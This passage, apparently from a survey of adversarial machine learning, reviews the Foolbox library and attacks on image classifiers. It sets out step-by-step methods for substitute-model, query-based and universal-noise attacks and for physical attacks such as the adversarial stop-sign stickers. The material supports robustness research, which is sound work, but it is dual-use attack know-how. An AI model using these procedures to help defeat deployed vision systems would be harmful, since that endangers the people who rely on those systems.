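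A subtler variant is to normalise the images once, outside the wrapper, and set the bounds to the normalised range of roughly −2.1 to 2.6. Clean accuracy is then correct, but the budget applies to the normalised values. Since normalisation divides by about 0.23, a budget of 8/255 allows real changes of only about 1.8 brightness steps instead of 8. The results will look plausible but considerably overstate the model's robustness.

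Leaving out `eval()` keeps the network in training mode. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation layers, which in training mode rescale each image using the average of its batch, so the label of one image depends on the other 15 images in the batch. These layers also update their stored averages on every pass, so the attack alters the network as it runs. In networks with dropout, training mode switches off random units, so the same image can get different labels on two passes. Foolbox gives a warning when it wraps a PyTorch model in training mode.

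Users also sometimes read `raw` where they should read `clipped`. This rarely matters with PGD, which keeps its noise within the budget, but it is a serious mistake with a minimum-norm attack, whose raw noise can exceed the budget. If the Carlini–Wagner attack finds noise of length 1.3 for an image, the raw result at a budget of 0.5 still has noise of length 1.3. Someone who fed the raw images back into the network would find nearly all of them mislabelled at every budget and report a robust accuracy close to zero.

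If an image that Foolbox marked as adversarial gets the correct label in the user's own code, the Foolbox documentation recommends comparing the logits from the wrapper with those from the network. If the logits differ, the preprocessing usually differs too. Even in normal use, a network can give different answers for the same image when it is very close to the boundary between two classes, because some operations on graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Rounding brightness values to whole numbers when saving an image can also remove very small noise.

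### From one image at a time to EagerPy

The first Foolbox was almost entirely a tool for minimum-norm attacks. Even FGSM searched for the smallest step that would change the label, instead of taking a fixed budget as it normally does. According to the old documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, a closely related attack tried up to 1,000 step sizes by default, from small to large, and stopped at the first that worked. In version 3, FGSM takes a fixed budget, so two papers that both report "FGSM from Foolbox" may have measured different things.

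For each image, the first version also recorded the smallest noise found so far, along with the model, criterion and distance. The user could pass this record to a second attack to continue where the first attack had stopped. `CompositeModel` combined the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, which allowed gradient-based attacks on models without their own gradients.

Version 1 of Foolbox attacked one image at a time. Running 40 steps of PGD on 16 images took 640 separate gradient computations, each of which left most of a GPU idle. Version 2.0 added support for batches, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a copy of the project's release notes. With batches, the same attack takes 40 computations, each on 16 images at once.

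NumPy was still a bottleneck. Rauber and colleagues had written the attacks in NumPy because every framework can convert its data to NumPy arrays. But NumPy computes on the main processor, while networks usually run on a GPU, so the program had to copy the images to the GPU and the gradients back at every step. For a 224-by-224 colour image, each copy contained 150,528 numbers.

Developers of a library like Foolbox used to have to support a single framework or rewrite everything for each one, according to *EagerPy* (2020). *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the solution, a complete rewrite of Foolbox that became version 3. Version 3 uses EagerPy, another library by Rauber, Bethge and Brendel.

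EagerPy wraps each framework's data in a thin layer that provides the same commands for all of them. The frameworks have similar operations with different names. When finding the largest value along one dimension of an array, for example, PyTorch calls that dimension `dim`, while TensorFlow and NumPy call it `axis`. An attack in Foolbox 3 uses EagerPy's command, and EagerPy calls the matching operation in the framework the images came from. It does the same for gradients. The data stays on the GPU throughout, and Foolbox returns the images in the same format as the input.

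Release 3.2.0 added a speed comparison of versions 1, 2 and 3, and Rauber and colleagues describe version 3 as "much faster" than both earlier versions. The size of the gain depends on the attack, the batch and the hardware. Much of the gain over version 1 probably comes from processing images in batches instead of one at a time.

### Bugs and upkeep

Release notes matter more for a library of attacks than for most software, because a bug in an attack usually weakens it, which makes classifiers look more robust. The bug doesn't cause a crash, and researchers testing their own defence may even welcome the result.

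According to Ecosyste.ms, the version 3 releases fixed several faults of this kind:

| Release | Year | Changes to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3.0 | 2020 | Bug fixes for DDN and Brendel–Bethge; targets for PGD |
| 3.3.1 | 2021 | "Serious" bug fix for salt-and-pepper noise |
| 3.3.2 | 2022 | Bug fix for HopSkipJump, a labels-only attack; new PGD variant with the Adam optimiser |
| 3.3.3 | 2022 | The new PGD variant now really uses Adam; check that inputs lie within the bounds |
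| 3.3.4 | 2024 | New momentum version of FGSM; wrapper for models with random behaviour |

The fault in the Adam variant shows how such errors go unnoticed. In release 3.3.2, the attack ran and produced noise but did not use Adam, so anyone who compared it with ordinary PGD and found no benefit from Adam had not tested the optimiser.

Foolbox 3.3.4, released in March 2024, has two additions, according to Safety CLI, a service that tracks Python packages. One is a wrapper that applies expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over several random passes through a model. This technique helps against defences that randomly alter each image before classifying it.

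In 2017, Rauber and colleagues set a version numbering rule to keep results comparable. A release could affect benchmark results if it changed the second number, but not if it changed only the third, so anyone comparing two classifiers needed only to match the first two numbers. Later releases didn't follow this rule. The "serious" fix in 3.3.1 and the HopSkipJump fix in 3.3.2 changed only the third number, though both could change results. Reporting the full version number is therefore safer. The other items on Rauber and colleagues' list still apply: the images, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion and the distance.

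Foolbox is now largely dormant. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, which collects statistics on open-source projects, found that the repository had received no commits, new issues or proposed changes in the past year. The last recorded push was in December 2025, 29 issues were open, and the newest release was still 3.3.4. Rauber had written about 70% of the 1,437 commits. People still use Foolbox, and they downloaded it nearly 14,000 times in one month of 2026 from PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

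The project's tests use PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both more than four years old. Rauber and colleagues expect newer versions to work in general, but nobody regularly checks them. Foolbox also depends on EagerPy, whose latest release was in August 2021, according to piwheels' *eagerpy*. A future change to PyTorch or JAX could break Foolbox or EagerPy.

The version of Foolbox a user gets can depend on where they install it from. PyPI supplies release 3.3.4, but in April 2026 conda-forge, another common source of Python packages, still offered 3.3.1, which has neither the fix to HopSkipJump nor the check on bounds.

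### Other libraries

CleverHans, the first library of attacks, worked only with TensorFlow for several years. Its developers were also worried about inconsistent code. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* argues that without a standard implementation of an attack, a good score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was badly written. CleverHans includes adversarial training as well as attacks, whereas Foolbox leaves training to the user.

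Gaps in early Foolbox led others to write their own tools. *pytorch adversarial box*, from the Canadian research institute Borealis AI, lists the Carlini–Wagner attack, black-box attacks and adversarial training among the features Foolbox lacked. Foolbox has since added the first two. Borealis AI stopped maintaining its early library and directed users to its successor, AdverTorch.

| Library | Frameworks | Scope |
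|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Attacks only |
| CleverHans | TensorFlow at first; PyTorch and JAX since version 4 | Attacks and adversarial training |
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | PyTorch, TensorFlow and others | Attacks, defences, poisoning and attacks on privacy |
| AdverTorch | PyTorch | Attacks, defences and adversarial training |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch | Attacks only |

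Rauber and colleagues compared the first four in 2020. They wrote that ART, whose design was inspired by the original Foolbox, had the same speed problem, and that AdverTorch had gained speed by supporting only PyTorch. They were describing competitors to their own library, and the comparison is now six years old. The main advantage they claimed for Foolbox, one fast code base for several frameworks, matters little to a researcher who works only in PyTorch.

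The libraries now differ more in maintenance than in speed. Version 4 of CleverHans came out in 2021, while ART was still getting new releases in 2025. The software directory entry *adversarial attacks pytorch* describes Torchattacks as regularly updated, which is weaker evidence than a dated release. ART is the natural choice for a new project that also needs defences or poisoning attacks. Foolbox remains useful for its minimum-norm attacks and for repeating earlier experiments, if the user installs the same release as the original researchers and a version of PyTorch from the same period.

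## Does the noise work on hidden models, on other images and through a camera?

Most attacks in Foolbox need the model's gradients, compute new noise for every image, and pass the altered pixel values straight to the classifier. A real attacker may be unable to do any of this. For example, someone trying to fool a photo-tagging service sees only its answers, and someone trying to fool a car has to do it through the camera.

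### Noise computed on another model

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can compute noise on a different model and hope that it also works on the hidden one. Researchers call this transfer. To test it, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C shared A's design but learned from the other half. The researchers computed the smallest noise that fooled A on each test image, then gave the altered images to B and C.

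| Change to the test images | Typical change per pixel | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest noise that fools A | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Noise for A, scaled up | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At its smallest size, the noise hardly transferred to C, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past A's decision boundary and other networks' boundaries lie in slightly different places. Moderately larger noise transferred much more, while random noise of the same size still had almost no effect. Transfer also depends on which network the noise was made for and which one receives it. The smallest noise for B caused errors on only 6.25% of images when given to A.

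ImageNet classifiers behave in a similar way. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) computed untargeted noise on each of five networks and tried it on the other four, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Noise with a typical change of less than 2 brightness steps fooled the network it came from but transferred poorly. Noise with a typical change of about 23 steps, far more than the common budget of 8/255 allows, reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%.

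### Training a substitute

To use transfer, the attacker needs a model to compute the noise on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train one without a large set of labelled images, by getting the labels from the hidden model itself:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the hidden model and record its labels.
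3. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient of the substitute's score for the recorded label.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 3,200 after five. Step 4 makes the method practical because it picks images along directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and these images are the most useful for locating the hidden model's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues used Gaussian noise to choose the new images, the substitutes failed to learn.

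The researchers tested the method on models hosted by three companies. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The companies' systems trained these models automatically, and the researchers didn't know what kind of model each one was. However, they had created the models in their own accounts and, as Liu and colleagues point out, controlled the training data, which came from small sets such as MNIST. The results therefore don't show that the method works on a large commercial classifier of photographs.

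Liu and colleagues computed noise on ImageNet networks and sent the altered images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know Clarifai's model or training data, and they did not query it to train a substitute model. Its labels also differed from ImageNet's. Both untargeted and targeted adversarial examples transferred.

### Momentum, ensembles and recent transfer rates

The basic iterative method is a poor choice for transfer, although it fools the model it runs on almost every time. Its many small steps fit the noise closely to that one model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the method so that each step also depends on the earlier gradients:

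m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁
δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(m), −ε, ε)

Here g is the current input gradient, and μ sets how much of the running total m carries over. If μ is 1 and the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.5, then 0.4, then −0.2, the running total is 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.7. The total is still positive at the third step, so the pixel value keeps rising, whereas the basic method would lower it. This smooths out reversals that may be specific to one model. Dong and colleagues also attacked several models at once, and won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference.

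In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most of them computed the noise on a ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network mislabelled. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
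|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

MEF looks for noise that would still raise the loss if the noise changed slightly. OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed copies of the image. Both methods make the noise depend less on the details of the source model, and their noise transfers to transformers, on which older attacks mostly failed.

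Attacking several source models at once also helps. When Wang and colleagues combined momentum with a simple average over four convolutional networks, the error rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

These rates depend heavily on the budget. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a quarter of the budget in the table, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) adopts the smaller budget for its own transfer tests on about 190 models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Wang and colleagues add that many new methods looked good only because their inventors had compared them with weak alternatives, and that the strongest methods often need many gradients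 per step.

### Why a chosen wrong label seldom transfers

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds with any of 999 wrong labels, so the noise has transferred even if one network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and another labels it "fox". Targeted noise transfers only if both networks give the wrong label the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues found that targeted noise computed on a single network almost never produced the target label on another. When they computed the noise on several networks together, a large proportion did.

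Their solution worked on the convolutional networks of 2016 but does not work on transformers. Wang and colleagues made targeted noise from four convolutional networks, again with a simple average, and it produced the chosen label on less than 1% of images for each of four transformers. The best method they tested was L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step. With noise from a ResNet-50 alone, it produced the chosen label on 41.5% of images for ViT, 84.3% for Swin and 80.5% for VGG-16. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, yet it did better than the methods made for targeted ones. A network trained on adversarial examples gave the chosen label on only 0.2% of images.

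### Estimating gradients from scores

If the hidden model returns a score for every class, the attacker can, for example, estimate the gradient without a second model. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised slightly, then with it lowered by the same amount from the original, and divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two pixel values. Repeating this for every pixel value in a 224-by-224 colour image takes 301,056 queries for a single gradient.

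A cheaper estimate changes all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures how the loss changes along it, and averages over many such directions:

g ≈ average of u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ.

Each pair of queries gives the slope in only one direction, so the estimate is rough unless there are many pairs. Later attacks needed fewer queries because they searched only coarser patterns, for example by changing whole blocks of pixels together.

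The Square Attack does not estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which tries a change and keeps it if it helps. The L∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, shift the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original image.
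3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the lead of the correct class.

On a 224-by-224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3. Every pixel value stays at one end of its allowed range unless it is too close to black or white. Squares suit convolutional networks because their filters cover small square patches, and a square fills more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. On a ResNet-50, changing randomly scattered pixels instead of squares raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

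Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 0.05 (nearly 13 brightness steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Bandits: failures | Bandits: average queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: median queries |
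|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. This is consistent with the finding that random noise is weak, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such stripes and the budget is large.

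Random search can also beat gradient attacks when the gradients are misleading. PGD needed 10,000 starts on the MNIST networks with logit penalties, but one run of the Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries did about as well. It reduced accuracy to 6.1% on the network with clean logit pairing, where PGD did slightly better, and to 2.6% on the network with logit squeezing, where PGD did slightly worse.

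### The Boundary Attack

Many services return only a label, without scores. Most small changes to an image leave its label the same, so they don't show which direction a search from the original image should take. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoided this problem with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original.

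1. **Start.** For an untargeted attack, draw every pixel value at random, and redraw the image if the model happens to give it the original label. For a targeted attack, use a photograph of the target class.
2. **Step sideways.** Add a small random change, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original image is the same as before. Query the model. If the label is now the correct one, discard the step and draw another.
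3. **Step inwards.** If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the move only if the label stays wrong.
4. **Adjust the step sizes.** Close to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of this length, so shorten them. If half or more do, lengthen them. Shorten the inward steps if too few succeed, and lengthen them if most do.
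5. **Repeat** until the inward steps have shrunk almost to nothing.

The image thus moves along the boundary, getting closer to the original where possible. In a targeted example, an image that started as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The final noise is about as small as that from gradient-based attacks. On a ResNet-50, its median length was about 15% greater than DeepFool's and a third less than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. Finding it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Much of this effort went into precision that few attackers would want, since the typical change per pixel value was less than a tenth of a brightness step.

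The attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it. Against networks with defensive distillation, it needed noise about 8% longer than usual on MNIST and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found a similar pattern.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. These were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. A few pictures needed very little noise, but most needed changes of typically about 8 to 25 brightness steps, which people could sometimes notice. The test covered only a handful of pictures.

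### Fewer queries with HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label and gets almost no information from it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those answers too. It first finds the boundary with a binary search between the current image and the original. It then takes a tiny step in each of 100 or more random directions and queries the model after each one. A direction counts as +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if the correct label returns. The average of the directions, weighted by these signs, approximates the direction of the gradient at the boundary. The attack takes a long step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and returns to the boundary with another binary search.

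The table shows the median L2 length of the noise after a given number of queries, for a ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

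For images of this size, a length of 9.75 means a typical change of about 6 brightness steps per value, and 0.84 means about half a step. A thousand queries are therefore enough to produce faint untargeted noise for a typical photograph, but targeted noise still changes each value by about 7 steps after 20,000 queries. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median length of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000.

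Whether this many queries is practical depends on the service. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. Each query also costs money, and a provider could treat thousands of nearly identical images from one account as fraud. Transfer attacks avoid these problems because they need no queries, except any used to train a substitute model.

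### One pattern for many images

All of these attacks compute new noise for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single noise pattern that changes the labels of most images. With C(x) again standing for the label of image x, the pattern δ must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for at least a chosen share of images.

The method builds the pattern from a sample of images. It adds the current pattern to an image and, if the label doesn't change, uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra noise that changes the label. It adds this noise to the pattern, shrinks the pattern to fit the budget, and moves on to the next image. Later additions can undo earlier ones, so the method goes through the sample repeatedly until the pattern works on enough images. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a small part of the data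 set is enough.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that patterns limited to 4% of the images' norm changed the labels that the leading classifiers of the time gave to about 80% or more of images. In the L∞ norm, 4% is about 10 brightness steps for an image that contains a fully bright pixel. These rates include label changes on images that the network had already mislabelled, so they are not quite the same as error rates.

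The patterns also worked on networks other than the one they were computed on, including VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern once, on a model other than the target, and add it to any picture. However, noise fitted to one image can be smaller. DeepFool's noise for a ResNet-50 was well below one brightness step per value.

An attacker can also put a universal pattern on the camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that alters every picture the camera takes, so the attacker does not have to touch the objects being photographed.

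### Printed photographs

An attack through a camera has to work despite changes the attacker doesn't control. A printer alters the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and the angle and lighting vary. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing clean and adversarial images side by side, photographing the pages with a phone, and cropping the photographs automatically. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that no longer fooled the classifier after these steps.

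*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that many adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed, especially those made with FGSM. The iterative method's more precise noise was more fragile, probably because it depends on small details that printing and photography destroy. Some printed images also fooled an image-recognition app on a phone. However, the researchers tested under easy conditions, holding the camera roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* concludes that such prints seem to work only in limited settings.

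*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and the results were less favourable to the attacker. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD noise, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. The attack worked when the noise was designed for the printer and camera, by computing the loss from the network's output on the printed and photographed image. Accuracy then fell to zero in many tests, although the same noise did poorly when given to the network directly as a file.

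### The turtle and the stop sign

Designing noise for one printer and one camera position is not enough if the object or the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Athalye and colleagues, introduced a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of conditions, such as rotations, distances and lighting, and looks for noise that works on average over all of them:

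maximise the average of log pₜ(r(x + δ)) over random transformations r,

where pₜ is the probability of the target label. At each step, the attacker draws some transformations at random, computes the input gradient through each one, and averages the gradients. Changes that help only at one angle cancel out, and changes that help at most angles add up.

The method also works for solid objects if the transformation includes rendering a 3D model. The attacker then computes a colour pattern for the object's surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed one of the first adversarial objects that did not have to face the camera, a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

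Road signs are the best-known physical target. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed noise under an L1 penalty to choose the few places to cover, then computed the colours. The classifier mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign, as intended, in all images from stationary tests and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

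The stickers are not adversarial noise in the usual sense, because anyone can see them and nothing limits how much they change the pixels they cover. People still recognise the stop sign because they ignore the stickers, which look like ordinary vandalism. Since the stickers make a conspicuous change to a small area, the result provides little evidence about faint noise over a whole picture.

### Moving cars and complete systems

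Researchers disagreed from the start about whether such attacks threaten cars. Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, and that noise that works from one position usually fails from others. The turtle and the stickers both worked over a range of positions, which partly answered that objection.

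Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The classifier in the sticker experiment received an image of the sign alone, but a car needs a detector, which finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. The standard detectors they tested still recognised the stickered signs. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled two of the standard detectors, Faster RCNN and YOLO, including with physical objects, but they needed large changes. By the end of 2017, even the sceptics accepted that physical attacks on detectors were possible, but nobody in this exchange had shown one that was both reliable and faint.

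Commercial systems have since turned out to be harder to fool than the networks in research papers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks against commercial sign-recognition systems. One attack could succeed every time against one function of one system, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. The paper attributes much of the gap to a common design in which the system stores the location of each sign it detects. An attack that hides a sign in 85% of video frames may still fail if the system detects the sign in one of the other frames.

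### Have real attackers used it?

Apruzzese and colleagues argued against worrying about gradient-based attacks in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) similarly argues that attackers facing systems that detect break-ins on computer networks have no access to gradients, can rarely query the system, and do better with simple changes made blindly.

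Inputs to intrusion detectors are tightly constrained, whereas almost any small change to a photograph leaves a valid photograph, and many image services answer queries from anyone. Someone could also attack a hidden model with the Square Attack or the Boundary Attack without contradicting the title, because neither computes gradients. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, because one mislabelled picture looks like an ordinary mistake.

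Researchers ran all the known successful attacks on MetaMind, Amazon, Google, Clarifai and the commercial sign-recognition systems as tests. Attackers often have easier options. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down.

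## Why can such a small change alter the answer?

Researchers still disagree about what makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial noise. Some blame the nearly linear way networks compute. Others blame the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the training data, or the way a network stores what it has learned.

Szegedy and colleagues, who found the effect in deep networks, tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to each of them. A random test image would almost never be adversarial, but every image would have an adversarial example nearby. The suggestion did not explain why training would produce this pattern.

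### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, tiny changes to the pixel values added up to a large change in the score. The total grows with the number of inputs, even if the largest change to any pixel stays the same. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear units to make them easier to train.

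Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved an MNIST digit further and further along the FGSM direction. The logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets of the input space. They also attacked an average of 12 networks with an ε of 0.25, and it mislabelled 91.1% of the images, so the quirks of single networks are not the main cause either.

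Linearity could also explain why adversarial noise transfers between networks. Networks trained for the same task would learn similar weights, so noise aimed at one would push the others toward errors too. To test this, the researchers made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When a softmax classifier without hidden layers was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which responds only to images close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Nine wrong digits are possible, so even the RBF network, the less linear of the two, agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance would predict.

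Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that adding inputs increases both the effect of the noise and the score that the noise has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave a linear classifier 51 times as many inputs. The noise that fooled it on 99% of the digits had an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool. But enlarging a picture adds almost no new information, so the test is weak evidence about images with more independent detail.

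Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white to change the classifier's answer, and anyone can see that change.

Their third objection is that linearity alone does not predict how the noise differs between classifiers. The noise that fools a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is clearly visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attacker is partly redrawing the digit. The noise that fools GoogLeNet is much fainter and looks meaningless.

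Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because a network's slope can stay nearly the same across many regions, and a single FGSM step does fool most ordinary networks. But PGD succeeds more often than FGSM, which shows that changes in slope matter too.

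### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary between two classes must separate the images within that part, but training barely constrains where the boundary runs outside it.

Suppose each image has two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ labels every image correctly, and each image is 1 away from the boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ also labels every image correctly, but each image is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from its boundary. An attacker can change the second classifier's label with a small change to the image, mostly to x₂, which never varies in the data.

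The same can happen when the second value varies a little. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° along a direction in which the data's variance is a millionth of that in the useful direction. The tilt changes the label of 0.2% of images but cuts the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random change would rarely point in this direction, so the classifier would still withstand random noise.

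They attributed the strongest tilts to overfitting, in which a classifier uses directions in which the images vary little to fit its last few training images. If so, better regularisation, which keeps the classifier from fitting the training set too closely, should remove the strongest adversarial examples. Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, and deep networks may behave differently. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

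Tilting can explain only adversarial examples that lie outside the set of natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that also found adversarial examples inside that set.

### Why random noise has to be so much larger

In a space with d dimensions, the component of a random vector along any particular direction is typically 1/√d of the vector's length. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is a distance r away, random noise therefore needs a length of about r√d to reach it. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is about 388. The factor of 55 between sign noise and random noise in the linear example comes from the same square root.

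In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that this also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their boundaries are flat enough. They also showed that the factor becomes √(d/m) when an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs noise only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs.

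Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, restricting the noise to between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The average length of the noise was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, which suggests that the boundaries are almost flat near the images. They also built noise out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a network labelled the altered image "pineapple".

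The theorem explains how a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail on adversarial noise. It does not explain why the boundary is so close to the images, because that distance, r, is one of its inputs. A very robust classifier with flat boundaries would have the same ratio between the two kinds of noise.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, and that they lie so close to the original images because, in high dimensions, even a few errors are close to almost every input.

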